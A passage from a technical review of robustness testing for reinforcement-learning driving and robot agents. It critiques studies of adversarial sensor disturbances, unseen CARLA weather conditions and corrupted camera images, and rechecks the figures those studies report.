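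On the humanoid, the penalty raised the reward under the most harmful errors from 884 to 6,074, and the reward with exact readings from 5,271 to 6,624. Simply training on harmful observations did much worse. When half the training steps contained them, PPO on a one-legged robot earned 174 with exact readings, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. The study reports results for only one error bound per robot, so it does not show what happens with larger errors.

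A driving policy cannot be smooth everywhere, since at some distance it has to switch from waiting to going. Suppose the smallest safe gap is 30 m and a reading can be wrong by up to 10 m, which corresponds to ε = 0.05 if the program rescales 0–200 m to 0–1. Only a reading of 40 m or more then guarantees a safe gap. An agent can move the switch to about 40 m, where both waiting and going are safe, but it will then turn down many safe gaps.

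### Learning the adversary

A measured worst-case score depends on how well the search found damaging disturbances. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed that, for a fixed policy, this search is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary receives the true state, outputs the altered observation, and is rewarded with the negative of the agent's reward, so it can learn to plan over many steps. On a simulated four-legged robot, a PPO policy scored 5,687 without disturbance and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. Under a learned adversary with the same bound on the disturbance, it scored −872 because the robot moved backwards.

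The researchers then trained the two networks in turn, first updating the agent against a fixed adversary and then the adversary against a fixed agent. While the adversary stays fixed, the agent faces a partially observable decision process, so remembering earlier observations can help it.

A small grid example in the paper shows why smoothness alone may be insufficient. An agent uses an exact table, instead of a neural network, to find the best route past several traps. An adversary that shifts the agent's observed position by one cell can make it hit a trap repeatedly. The fault lies in the policy itself, which works only if the observed position is correct. A policy with memory, computed for the same adversary, earned close to the full reward.

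On four simulated robots, the researchers attacked each agent in six ways and kept the lowest score.

| Robot | Plain PPO | Smoothness penalty | Learned adversary and memory | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,086 | 2,908 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Four-legged "ant" | −872 | 2,511 | 716 | 3,765 |
| "Half-cheetah" | −660 | 3,028 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

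The combination did best on all four tasks, though its lead on the walker was very small. Strengthening the smoothness penalty did not make up for the lack of a learned adversary. On the hopper, the strongest penalty cut the score without disturbances to 1,436, and the agent still did worse than those trained against one.

### Driving agents trained under constraints

A penalty needs a fixed weight κ, and a poor choice makes the agent either fragile or sluggish. He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, set a limit on the policy's change instead:

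maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[c] ≤ d.

The quantity c measures how far the worst disturbance shifts the probabilities of keeping the lane, moving left and moving right, and its limit d is 0.0001. The program turns this limit into a penalty λ(c − d) and raises the weight λ while c exceeds d. The disturbance multiplies the readings by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and adds an offset between −0.05 and 0.05. The agent acts on exact readings in training, where the disturbance enters only through c, and on disturbed readings in testing.

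The method, OARL, made the policy far steadier but only slightly safer. In dense highway traffic in SUMO, the shift in action probabilities was 0.00007 for OARL, 0.004 for SAC and 0.019 for PPO. OARL averaged 1.40 collisions, while SAC and PPO each averaged 1.80, with standard deviations above 1. At normal density, PPO had fewer collisions than OARL (0.30 against 0.55). The agents trained only at normal density, so dense traffic was new to them, but the disturbance had the same bounds in training and testing.

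He, Huang and Lv (2023), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an adversary that alters both the observations and the dynamics. They also added a safety mask, which gives zero probability to any action that would violate a calculated minimum safe distance. The resulting agent had no collisions at any of three traffic densities, two of which were absent from training. In dense traffic with disturbed observations, PPO collided 9.92 times, apparently out of ten episodes, and OARL 1.58 times. OARL collided 2.18 times in the same traffic without disturbance, so its collisions seem to come from the traffic rather than the disturbance.

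It is unclear how much of the new agent's record is due to robust training. The mask takes the vehicle's state as input. If it received exact distances while the policy received disturbed ones, it could block dangerous actions whatever the policy had learned. A fair comparison would give OARL and PPO the same mask, with the same disturbed readings that the policy receives as its input. The agent also completed every merge from an on-ramp, a road layout absent from its training, but OARL completed 99% without a mask.

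The same group later developed DARRL, which the two left-turn studies use as a baseline. According to Fan and colleagues, DARRL's adversary searches one time step at a time for the error most likely to cause a collision, and the agent learns under a constraint.

### Two studies of the left turn

In IGCARL, the method of Fan and colleagues, the adversary receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, rather than the negative of the agent's reward. The agent's reward rises with speed, so a car held at a standstill for all 30 steps earns 0, while one that drives at 12 m/s and crashes at step 15 earns 14 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 11. An adversary that only minimises the agent's reward would therefore gain more by stopping the car than by crashing it.

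The agent maximises its own reward under two constraints. One limits the difference between its actions for clean and disturbed observations. The other requires its actions on clean observations to have a low collision risk, as estimated by the adversary's critic. The second constraint should preserve the agent's ability to drive with working sensors.

The table gives success rates over 200 test episodes per run, with the adversary free to disturb every step.

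| Bound ε | PPO | SAC | TD3 | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 100% | 100% | 74.40% | 98.50% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 41.30% | 99.20% | 57.00% | 97.40% | 96.00% |
| 0.03 | 3.50% | 35.38% | 3.38% | 57.25% | 74.50% |
| 0.05 | 1.00% | 6.50% | 5.33% | 68.17% | 87.17% |

The paper's text reports a success rate above 90% without disturbances for TD3, a relative of SAC whose policy outputs one exact action, but the paper's own results show 74.40%. At a disturbance bound of ε = 0.01, plain SAC did slightly better than IGCARL, so IGCARL's special training helped only at the larger bounds. The paper's headline gain of 27.9% over DARRL is relative, and amounts to 19 percentage points at ε = 0.05.

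Wei and colleagues limited their adversary to five of the 30 steps, so it has to learn when to act as well as how. Their method, CARRL, stores disturbed and undisturbed steps separately and draws equally from both for each training batch. Otherwise, disturbed steps would make up at most a sixth of the data. CARRL also limits how much the agent's action distribution changes, but only on disturbed steps.

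| Bound ε | PPO | SAC-Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 100% | 96.33% | 81.67% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 17.83% | 68.00% | 48.17% | 96.33% |
| 0.05 | 12.67% | 48.17% | 42.17% | 95.60% |
| 0.07 | 10.00% | 38.67% | 34.83% | 61.33% |

Wei and colleagues report that CARRL lowers the collision rate by at least 22.66%. This figure is in percentage points. At ε = 0.07, the collision rate is 61.33% for SAC-Lag, a version of SAC trained under a safety constraint, and 38.67% for CARRL, a relative reduction of 37%. At that bound, each method's success rate exactly equals the other's collision rate, with the same spread of 0.29 points. SAC-Lag's spread was 5 to 10 points at the smaller bounds, so a copying error is possible and the figure needs checking against the raw results.

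CARRL also drives more slowly, averaging 10.98 m/s with undisturbed observations, against 12.97 m/s for PPO. At the maximum deceleration of 7.6 m/s², a car needs 7.9 m to stop from CARRL's average speed and 11.1 m from PPO's. Some of CARRL's advantage may therefore come from its lower speed. Comparing it with a PPO agent trained to drive at 11 m/s would help to measure how much.

The success rates of 87.17% and 95.60% at ε = 0.05 are not evidence that CARRL is better than IGCARL, because one adversary could act at every step and the other at only five steps, and neither paper tests both methods. The same baselines also score differently in the two papers without any disturbance. SAC succeeds in 100% of episodes in the IGCARL study and 89.17% in the CARRL study, DARRL in 98.50% and 81.67%, and TD3 in 74.40% and 87.33%. The studies use different models of the surrounding traffic and different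 training settings, and either could contribute to these gaps. DARRL's weak result under disturbance in the CARRL study partly reflects its low success rate there without disturbance.

### Whether any agent met a new severity

Neither paper states whether one policy was tested at all the disturbance bounds or a separate policy was trained for each. Only testing the same policy at different bounds shows generalisation across severities, since a policy retrained for each bound is specialised to that bound.

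The IGCARL scores look more like those of separate policies. Every error allowed at ε = 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so a fixed policy's true worst case cannot improve as the bound grows. Yet IGCARL's success rose by 13 points between these bounds. With a single set of 200 episodes at each bound, the standard error is about 4 points, so random variation in the test traffic is unlikely to explain the rise. DARRL, the other method that trains on disturbances, rose by 11 points, while every method that doesn't train on them had almost completely failed by 0.05. Separate training at each bound would explain this pattern if the larger errors happened to produce better policies.

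A weaker search at 0.05 could also explain the rise, because a learned adversary may miss the most harmful errors. Another possible explanation is that some runs are missing from the averages. A success rate over 200 episodes is a multiple of 0.5 points, so an average over five runs is a multiple of 0.1. The clean scores and those at 0.01 are consistent with five runs, but some of those at 0.03, such as 57.25%, are not. The whole row at 0.03 is consistent with four runs, and the row at 0.05 with three. The paper does not explain the difference. If the missing runs had low success rates, leaving them out would have raised the average.

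Testing the policy from the 0.05 experiment against an adversary limited to 0.03 would settle part of the question. If the policy succeeded in more than 74.50% of episodes, it would be the better one at both bounds.

CARRL's scores fall as the bound grows, which is consistent with testing one fixed policy at every bound but does not prove it. The paper's introduction mentions a default bound, but its value is uncertain because the 3.67% collision rate given there is the result at ε = 0.03, while the 46.1% reduction quoted beside it matches the gap at 0.05. If Wei and colleagues trained CARRL only at 0.03, its 95.60% at 0.05 is a strong extrapolation result, and the drop to 61.33% at 0.07 shows roughly where extrapolation fails. If they retrained it for each bound, the scores do not measure extrapolation.

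The number of runs is also uncertain here. Wei and colleagues report five seeds with 500 episodes each, which would make every average a multiple of 0.04 percentage points. Averages such as 89.17% and 17.83% don't meet this condition, and nearly all the averages fit three runs of 200 episodes. This hardly affects the large gaps between methods, but the stated spreads rest on less evidence than reported.

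### Transfer to other disturbances and traffic

Both studies also changed the type of disturbance, which tests generalisation whether or not the researchers retrained at each bound.

Fan and colleagues added random noise with ε = 0.05. IGCARL's action changed by no more than 0.15, while DARRL's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. If actions run from −1 to 1, a change of 0.15 corresponds to 1.1 m/s². Fan and colleagues reported no success or collision rates for this test, so it shows that random noise changes IGCARL's actions only slightly, but not that IGCARL drives safely under that noise.

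The CARRL study includes a harder transfer test. The researchers trained CARRL with at most five disturbed steps per episode, then let the adversary disturb every step. As a specialist for comparison, they trained HFRRL, a version of CARRL disturbed at every step in training. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than HFRRL's, and its success rate was 6.5% lower. If both figures are percentage points, CARRL had about 33 more episodes in every 100 than HFRRL in which the car neither arrived nor crashed. CARRL would then have avoided collisions largely by failing to complete the turn.

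Wei and colleagues also changed the traffic density, training at an arrival probability of 0.5 vehicles per second and testing at 0.3 and 0.7. In the denser traffic, CARRL succeeded in nearly 100% of episodes at ε = 0.03 and in more than 50% at 0.07. In the lighter traffic, it led the best baseline by 26.5 to 41.5 points. Both densities test generalisation to new traffic, and the higher one is probably harder than the training density.

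Fan and colleagues also trained at a density of 0.5, but their paper lists test densities of 0.03 and 0.07. At those values a vehicle would arrive only every 33 or 14 seconds, instead of every two seconds as in training, so both tests would be much easier than training. However, the success rate of FNI, another safety-focused baseline, dropped below 10% in the denser test at a large disturbance bound, which would be surprising at a nearly empty junction. The intended values may have been 0.3 and 0.7, as in the later study. Until someone confirms this, IGCARL's lead of about 10 points over DARRL at ε = 0.05 cannot count as evidence that it copes with denser traffic.

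### Why a locally steady policy can still fail

Fan and colleagues shifted each of five clean observations slightly, both in the direction that changes the action fastest and at right angles to it. TD3's actions changed less than those of any other baseline, yet its success rate against the learned adversary was 3.38% at ε = 0.03 and 5.33% at ε = 0.05.

Fan and colleagues suggest that TD3 is steady because its policy is deterministic, and conclude that local smoothness does not guarantee robustness. Determinism alone does not explain the steadiness, since a deterministic policy can also react steeply, but the conclusion is sound. Part of the reason is that the adversary could make larger changes than the local test allowed. The local test limited the total length of the change to 0.1, while the adversary could change all 26 components by 0.05 at once, a total length of 0.05 × √26, or about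 0.25. A policy can be flat within the smaller region and change sharply just outside it.

The adversary also acts repeatedly, so small shifts in acceleration can add up to a large error in position, even though each command looks almost normal. A steady policy may also be a poor one. TD3 already failed in a quarter of its clean episodes, so it had little margin for further errors.

At ε = 0.03, TD3 crashed in 45% of episodes and reached the target lane in 3%, so in about half of them it did neither. Its average speed fell from 13.0 to 8.2 m/s, so the disturbance often slowed or stopped the car, although the adversary was rewarded only for collisions. Measuring the change in single actions would not have revealed the collisions or the slowing, so a closed-loop test has to follow any test of smoothness.

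### Whether worst cases are realistic

Wei and colleagues argue that constant attacks are unrealistic, because dangerous moments are rare in real driving, and that training on them distorts what the agent learns. In their tests, HFRRL and DARRL collided more often than CARRL even with exact readings, which supports the second point. But their own adversary is also unrealistic. It attacks the five most dangerous steps of a left turn, whereas the timing of fog or a loose connector doesn't depend on which steps are most dangerous. Training against events that almost never occur can also make a car slower in ordinary driving.

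Defenders of worst-case tests reply that nobody knows in advance which faults will occur. Zhang and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that the return under the optimal adversary is a lower bound on the return under any disturbance from the same set. So if an agent drives well enough in the worst case, the tester does not need to know whether the real fault will be a bias, a delay or something unforeseen.

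This reply holds only if the real error stays within the bound in every component and at every step. In the earlier example of a 500 ms delay, the oncoming car's position was wrong by 7.5 m, which is 0.0375 on a 0–200 m scale and so within ε = 0.05. But if the agent's own car brakes at 7.6 m/s², the same delay makes its speed reading wrong by 3.8 m/s, which is 0.25 on a 0–15 m/s scale, five times the bound. If a car 40 m away disappears from the list and the program fills the gap with the maximum range, the car appears at 200 m, an error of 0.8.

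A worst-case test also depends on the search finding the true worst case. A learned adversary finds only some harmful disturbances, and a better one may find more, as happened with the four-legged robot. IGCARL's 87.17% is therefore an upper estimate of its worst-case success rate at ε = 0.05, and the true rate could be much lower. A lower bound requires a proof. The 2020 paper includes a method that can guarantee how far a bounded disturbance can move a policy's action, but that guarantee does not extend to the number of collisions.

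A worst-case result is most useful when it is good, because a high proven lower bound also holds for every milder disturbance in the set, including all smaller values of ε. A low score doesn't show how a policy handles milder disturbances, since a policy that a trained adversary can almost always defeat may still cope with ordinary sensor noise. Neither result applies to larger values of ε. For example, CARRL's success rate fell by less than one point between ε = 0.03 and 0.05, then by 34 points between 0.05 and 0.07.

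## Training and testing camera agents on unseen weather and light

A low sun or a wet road changes almost every pixel of a camera image, while the lane and the traffic stay where they were. A camera agent therefore has to learn which parts of the image matter for driving. Testers can check whether it has learned this by training it in some weather and light conditions and testing it in others.

### The 2017 baseline

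Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran an early test on unseen weather when they introduced the CARLA simulator. Their reinforcement learner used A3C, which trains a policy and a critic on several copies of the simulator at once. It had far more driving experience than the imitation learner they compared it with. Both agents learned in one town and four weathers: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain, and daytime just after rain. They were tested in two new weathers, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset.

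| Task | Reinforcement: training conditions | New weather | New town | Imitation: training conditions | New weather | New town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 89% | 86% | 74% | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| One turn | 34% | 16% | 12% | 89% | 90% | 59% |
| Navigation, empty streets | 14% | 2% | 3% | 86% | 84% | 40% |
| Navigation with traffic | 7% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 82% | 38% |

An episode counted as a success if the car reached its goal within the time the trip would take at 10 km/h. Collisions did not end the episode, so these rates do not measure safety.

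Dosovitskiy and colleagues conclude that new weather is easier than a new town, and attribute this to training data that covered several weathers but only one town. The imitator's results fit this explanation. The reinforcement learner's results fit it only on the straight road, since on the other tasks its scores fell about as much in new weather as in the new town. They report 25 episodes per test, but 34% and 89% are not possible scores out of 25. The two learned agents' scores are consistent with 25 episodes per weather, or 100 in the training weathers and 50 in the new ones. If so, the fall from 34% to 16% has a standard error of about 7 points and is probably real.

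They offer three explanations for the reinforcement learner's poor performance. The method is sensitive to its settings, and a realistic simulator is too slow for the usual search over dozens of them. Urban driving is harder than the games and mazes on which A3C had done well. The agent also trained without the altered images and dropout used for the imitator. They doubt that too little training was the cause, because a copy of the agent learned a maze task well in the same 10 million steps. This is weak evidence, though, because a maze has no traffic and much simpler images.

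The new weathers were also not harsh. On the hardest task, the third driver in the study, which had separate perception and planning modules, improved from 77% to 89% in the new weathers. Soft rain at sunset combines two conditions that the agents had encountered separately, so it tests combinatorial interpolation by Kirk and colleagues' definitions.

### Altering the training images

*Image augmentation* is the remedy that the 2017 agent lacked. The training program alters copies of the stored images but leaves the recorded action and reward unchanged. If a blue-tinted road and a grey one lead to the same reward, the agent is less likely to rely on colour.

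Kim, Ha and Kim (2025), in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish weak image alterations from strong ones. Their weak alteration shifts the image by a few pixels. Their strong ones also turn it grey, change its colours, cover a small patch, or apply a randomly weighted filter that changes its colour and texture. Strong alterations resemble new weather more closely, but they can disrupt learning. In methods such as SAC, the critic learns from targets it partly computes itself, so a badly distorted image can spoil the target as well as the input.

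A method called SVEA addresses this by computing the target y from the clean image only. For a clean image o and its altered copy o_α, the critic Q minimises

(Q(o, a) − y)² + (Q(o_α, a) − y)².

The altered copy of an image must still require the same action as the original. Turning images grey is harmless on an empty motorway, but it removes the colour of traffic lights. Small sideways shifts can also matter. In CARLA, Kim and colleagues use an image 420 pixels wide that covers 300° around the car, and shift it by up to 20 pixels, or about 14° of heading if the view is spread evenly. Training an agent to treat such images alike may make it slower to respond when the car is pointing the wrong way.

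### Training in many weathers

A simulator can also vary the weather itself. The 2017 version of CARLA includes 14 named presets, which combine seven weather conditions (clear, cloudy, three strengths of rain and two states after rain) with a midday or sunset sun. Unlike a colour filter, a preset changes shadows, reflections and puddles to match the scene.

Training in more presets leaves fewer new ones for testing. Variety alone is also not enough. The 2017 reinforcement learner trained in four weathers, but its success rate on single turns still fell by half in two new ones.

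### Keeping the agent's attention on the same pixels

Augmentation asks for the same answer from two images but does not control which pixels the answer comes from. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, add that control. Their method, SCPL, extends SAC with four requirements:

1. The critic must give the clean image and its altered copy the same value, as in SVEA.
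2. The program computes how strongly each pixel affects the critic's value, keeps the top 10% in CARLA and blanks out the rest. The critic must give the masked image nearly the same value as the full one, for both clean and altered images.
3. A further network must predict the reward and the encoded form of the next image from the current image and the action, again for both versions.
4. The policy must choose similar actions for both versions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π(· | o) and π(· | o_α).

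The last requirement resembles the smoothness penalty used against worst-case disturbances, but SCPL uses a random alteration, which may be much larger, instead of one chosen to do harm.

The mask in the second step is computed from the critic's gradients, without labels for lane lines or cars. If the critic has learned to follow a shadow, the mask keeps the shadow. Only the reward can correct this, and if the agent trains in only one kind of weather, following a misleading cue may earn as much reward as following the right one.

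Sun and colleagues support the fourth requirement with a theorem that limits the loss of return in the test weather to 2εγα²/(1 − γ)², where ε is here the largest advantage of one action over the policy's average, and α is the largest total variation distance between the agent's actions in the two weathers. The square on α cannot be right for small differences. If a new weather causes one wrong action in every thousand steps, each reducing the reward by 1, the discounted loss with γ = 0.99 is about 0.1, but the formula gives a limit of only about 0.02. The standard argument gives 2εα/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in this case. The conclusion that similar actions limit the loss still holds, but it applies to actions in the real test weather, and training compares only actions on altered images.

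Sun and colleagues used simulated robots with moving video backgrounds to test which parts of SCPL matter most. Plain SAC averaged 145 over five tasks. Adding the first two requirements raised the average to 733, adding the fourth as well raised it to 819, and using all four raised it to 853. They did not repeat this test for driving.

### From clear noon to rain and sunset

In CARLA, each agent trained on one motorway map at clear noon and was tested on the same map in five other weather conditions. It had 1,000 time steps to drive as far as possible without a collision. SGQN, one of the comparison methods, also uses a saliency mask, but applies it only to clean images.

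| Weather | SAC | SVEA | SGQN | SCPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 472 ± 110 | 297 ± 14 | 614 ± 41 | 643 ± 87 |
| Wet noon | 468 ± 68 | 353 ± 112 | 473 ± 187 | 564 ± 123 |
| Hard rain, noon | 306 ± 114 | 268 ± 89 | 406 ± 63 | 442 ± 199 |
| Wet sunset | 23 ± 16 | 125 ± 36 | 39 ± 17 | 271 ± 28 |
| Soft rain, sunset | 45 ± 25 | 22 ± 5 | 59 ± 44 | 243 ± 29 |
| Medium rain, sunset | 44 ± 24 | 42 ± 31 | 63 ± 46 | 242 ± 11 |

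The distances in the published table have no unit but are almost certainly in metres. The reward formula uses metres per second and steps of 0.05 s, so 1,000 steps last 50 s. Covering 643 m in that time means an average speed of 12.9 m/s (46 km/h), which is plausible for this task.

The agents trained only at clear noon, so their distances in the five test weathers measure generalisation. SCPL drove furthest in all five. In hard rain at noon, it kept 69% of its clean distance, compared with 66% for SGQN and 65% for plain SAC, so its longer distance there reflects better driving in any weather more than a special tolerance of rain. The gap was much wider at sunset, where SCPL kept about 40% of its clean distance and SAC kept between 5% and 10%.

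SVEA, which relies on augmentation alone, did worse than plain SAC. It drove 175 m less in the training weather and averaged 162 m over the five test weathers, compared with 177 m for SAC. It was clearly better than SAC only in wet sunset.

The distances are averages over three training runs, with ten episodes per weather. Sun and colleagues do not define the ± for these results, but for their robot tasks it is the standard deviation between runs. If the same holds here, SCPL's lead of 136 m over SAC in hard rain has a standard error of about 132 m, so it could easily be chance. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for SCPL's average in hard rain extends from zero to more than 900 m. If the ± is instead the spread over 30 single episodes, the lead would be much less likely to be chance, but the ± would not show how much the training runs differed.

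SCPL's lead at sunset is much more secure. In wet sunset, it drove 146 m further than the next best method, with a standard error of about 26 m. However, the results from the three sunset weathers are not independent evidence, because the same three trained policies drove in all of them.

Distance also depends on both speed and safety. An episode ends if the car collides, or if it is almost stationary after the first ten seconds, so SAC's 23 m in wet sunset could mean that the car crashed early or that it stopped. Sun and colleagues do not report collision rates. Even if an agent drove all 30 episodes in one weather without a collision, its true collision rate could still be nearly 10% per episode.

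### Keeping only what actions affect

Kim and colleagues try to remove the weather from what the policy receives. Their method, Self-Predictive Dynamics (SPD), rests on the idea that clouds and shadows do not reveal how the driver steered, whereas the movement of the lane markings does. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and several training tasks shape that list:

1. The program makes a weakly and a strongly altered copy of each image. A second network tries to tell from the encoded numbers which copy they came from, and the encoder learns to prevent this.
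2. An *inverse model* receives one weakly altered image and one strongly altered image from consecutive moments, and must infer the action taken between them.
3. A *forward model* uses the inferred action to predict the encoded form of the next image.

The reward also trains the encoder, which matters for safety. A stationary car ahead reveals little more about the agent's steering than a tree does, so the inverse model alone would do little to train the encoder to represent cars in particular. The encoder has to learn that from collisions during training.

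In the CARLA experiment, sun, rain, shadows and clouds varied between and within episodes, but Kim and colleagues describe no separate test weathers. After 100,000 training steps, SPD earned the highest average return over 20 test episodes, with three training runs per method. SODA, an older method, came close but learned more slowly. The result shows that SPD learns well in changing weather, but the experiment did not test it on unseen weather.

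Kim and colleagues also compared the encodings of images taken at almost the same spot in different weather. The distances between these encodings were 1.25 to 2.43 times as large for SODA as for SPD. Small distances are desirable only if the encodings of different situations stay far apart, because an encoder that gave every image the same encoding would reduce the distances to zero but be useless.

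SPD's evidence on unseen images comes from simulated robots. The agents trained in front of moving coloured circles and were then tested in front of videos of real driving. SPD's score fell from 984 to 893 on an object-spinning task and from 646 to 432 on a reaching task. It had the best score on eight of nine tasks with the new background. PAD, which keeps adapting during the test, lost nothing on the spinning task, but its starting score was only 690. These tests change the background and leave the robot clearly visible, whereas rain and low sun also obscure lane markings and other cars.

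Some earlier methods cropped test images to the centre, which cut away much of the altered background. In this experiment, Kim and colleagues removed that step for all methods so that cropping would not hide part of the disturbance, a precaution that applies to any camera test.

### Lane keeping in snow

Testing an agent in bad weather does not test it on unseen weather if it was trained in similar conditions. In *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, Jalal Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie (2025) trained four lane-keeping agents in CARLA with artificial snowflakes drawn over the images and some lane markings removed. They tested the agents on 50 random routes through the same four maps, again in snow. The only stated change from the training conditions was that tyre friction was reduced from 0.6 to 0.5, which affects the road surface but not the agents' observations.

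The best agent, AR-CADPG, combines the camera image with the car's speed, heading and sideways distance from the lane centre. In training, a second policy supplied 10% of each command to make the car drive badly. The typical error was 0.23 m for AR-CADPG and 0.42 m for DDPG, an older method trained without the second policy. The standard deviations were 0.11 m and 0.22 m. Since the squared error is the squared average offset plus the variance, most of each error seems to be a steady offset of roughly 0.20 m for AR-CADPG and 0.36 m for DDPG.

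Three problems limit what these figures show about snow. There is no test without snow, so we can't tell how much the snow worsened the driving. The agents also receive their sideways distance and heading as numbers, and if the simulator supplies these exactly, an agent could keep its lane without the camera. Repeating the test with a blank image would show whether it can. The definition of the error is also unclear. The formula subtracts the true sideways position from a predicted one, which measures how well a system estimates its position, but the text describes the error as how closely the car follows the lane.

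Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the agents on real driving data and ran them on a small robotic car, on a track with artificial snow and patches of oil. They report that AR-CADPG followed the track more steadily, but give no measurements.

### A good score in wet sunset

Wet sunset was hard for every agent in the SCPL study, so a high score there might look like strong generalisation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations*, report that their method does considerably better than its rivals in CARLA's wet sunset condition. Their agent first learns from internet videos, without rewards or actions, by grouping frames according to how quickly their contents change. The grouping is meant to preserve moving objects that occupy few pixels, such as pedestrians. The agent then learns to drive in CARLA.

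The published results are learning curves, averaged over five runs, for clear noon and wet sunset. Wang and colleagues take both weathers from an earlier pre-training study and do not mention keeping any weather out of training. Most likely, each agent was scored in the same weather in which it learned to drive. If so, the wet-sunset result comes from an agent trained in that weather and shows that pre-training speeds up learning there. It cannot then be compared with SCPL's 271 m, which comes from agents trained only at noon.

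A specialist would still be useful in the SCPL experiment. If a SAC specialist, trained and tested in wet sunset, drove 450 m, most of the fall from 472 m to 23 m would come from unfamiliarity with that weather, and SCPL would have recovered a little over half of it. If the specialist drove only 280 m, SCPL would already be close to what training in that weather can achieve.

### Why named weathers are not a severity scale

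The SCPL experiment trains agents in mild weather and tests them in harsh weather, as did the earlier study SECANT. This split suits how developers work, since data is easiest to collect on clear days, and it makes clear which weathers are new to the agent. It does not show how performance changes with severity, because the weather presets have no single order of severity.

All four agents drove much further in hard rain at noon than in wet sunset, where no rain was falling. At sunset, SCPL drove about the same distance in soft and medium rain, and SVEA drove further in medium rain. An average over the five weathers therefore depends heavily on how many of them are sunsets. SCPL leads the best rival by 69% when the average covers two noon weathers and three sunsets, but by about 53% when the noon and sunset averages are weighted equally.

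Switching presets in CARLA changes several conditions at once, which can include the sun's position and colour, the light from the sky, cloud, fog, rain and puddles. Wet sunset differs from clear noon in both the sun and the road surface, so the collapse there could come from the low sun, its reflection in the wet road, or both. Also testing on clear sunset, a preset CARLA has had since 2017, would help separate these causes. A true severity curve would require varying one quantity, such as the sun's height in degrees, and holding the rest fixed.

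Whether a weather preset is new to an agent depends on the agent's training conditions, so it can't be judged from the preset's name. The 2017 agents had trained in rain and at sunset, but not in soft rain at sunset. For SCPL, both the rain and the low sun were new.

### What simulated weather leaves out

The 2017 weather settings cover the scene in front of the camera, and the camera settings cover its position, direction, field of view and depth of field. Neither group includes water or dirt on the lens, wipers, or spray from other cars. Drops on a real lens can blur the same part of the image for many frames, whereas falling drops pass immediately. The settings also do not cover glare, when direct sun scatters inside the lens or saturates part of the sensor, or the time a real camera needs to adjust its exposure at a tunnel entrance. Fog is set for the whole atmosphere, with no setting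 for a dense patch or for headlights reflected back from it.

The 14 presets do not include snow, so Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues drew snowflakes onto the images. These flakes do not build up on the road or the lens, and the researchers had to remove lane markings separately.

Road users in the 2017 version do not adapt to the weather either. The description of the other cars covers lanes, traffic lights and speed limits, but gives no rule for slowing down in rain. Sun and colleagues list slippery surfaces among their test conditions but give no friction value, so the distances they report may reflect some loss of grip as well as the change in the image.

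Delavari and colleagues describe a more recent CARLA with changing weather, day–night cycles and cameras with adjustable internal parameters, but they still list transfer from simulator to road as an open problem. Testers should record the simulator version and every weather and camera setting, because two studies of "hard rain" may have used different images.

The agents' low-resolution input also hides some of the weather. With 420 pixels for 300°, a car 1.8 m wide is about three pixels across at a distance of 50 m. Fine rain streaks and small drops largely disappear at that resolution, so a good result is weak evidence of how an agent that needs a sharp image to see a pedestrian at the same distance would perform in rain.

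## Training and testing camera agents on corrupted or missing images

Rain and low sun change an image but usually leave the road visible. Mud on the lens, a loose cable or a failing sensor can remove part or all of the image. To keep driving, an agent must either use the remaining pixels or recognise that the image is bad and use other information.

### A racing agent with no training on bad images

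Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent to race against the clock in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. Ten times a second, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and 17 numbers describing the car's speed, acceleration, rotation and recent steering. On the Monza track, 94% of its laps were faster than the best lap by any of more than 130,000 human players. Each agent trained with one car, on one track and at one time of day, without added noise. The researchers did not aim to handle unseen conditions, so their disturbance tests show how an agent performs without preparation for them.

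| Disturbance at Monza | Result |
|---|---|
| 2% noise in the speed and motion inputs | All agents completed laps |
| 4% noise in the same inputs | A third of the agents completed laps |
| More than 6% noise in the same inputs | No agent could drive |
| Up to 10% of pixels black, chosen at random at each step | Agents consistently completed laps |
| 20% of pixels black, chosen the same way | No agent completed a lap |
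| The pixels that most affect steering black, at most about 5% of the image | Agents covered much less of the lap |
| A different time of day | No agent completed a lap |

A lack of information probably does not explain the failure at 20%. Vasco and colleagues also trained agents on images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have a quarter as many pixels as the originals, and these agents still raced, though more slowly. The comparison is rough, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, while blacking pixels out adds dark spots that were absent from the policy's training.

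The researchers identified the most important pixels by computing how strongly each part of the image affected the steering command. On straights the policy relied on distant features such as the tree line, and in tight bends on the nearby kerbs. This method picked out at most about 205 of the 4,096 pixels, but blacking them out did far more harm than blacking out 410 at random.

Random loss of 10% removes only about 20 of those 205 pixels, and the neighbours of each lost pixel usually show the same kerb. Targeted loss removes all 205 at every step. Random loss hits different pixels each time, so the steering errors it causes can partly cancel. The targeted test therefore resembles a worst-case disturbance limited only by the share of pixels removed. A useful control would be to black out patches of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. The test lacks this control, so it is unclear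 how much of the harm came from the importance of the pixels and how much from losing them in clusters.

A policy can also rely on parts of the image that it could have learned to drive without. The image includes the car's rear-view mirror, which the policy used, apparently to work out where it was on the track. Agents trained with the mirror blacked out still consistently beat the human record. But an agent trained with the mirror visible could fail if it lost the mirror during a race, because it never had to learn to drive without it.

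### Predicting the next image

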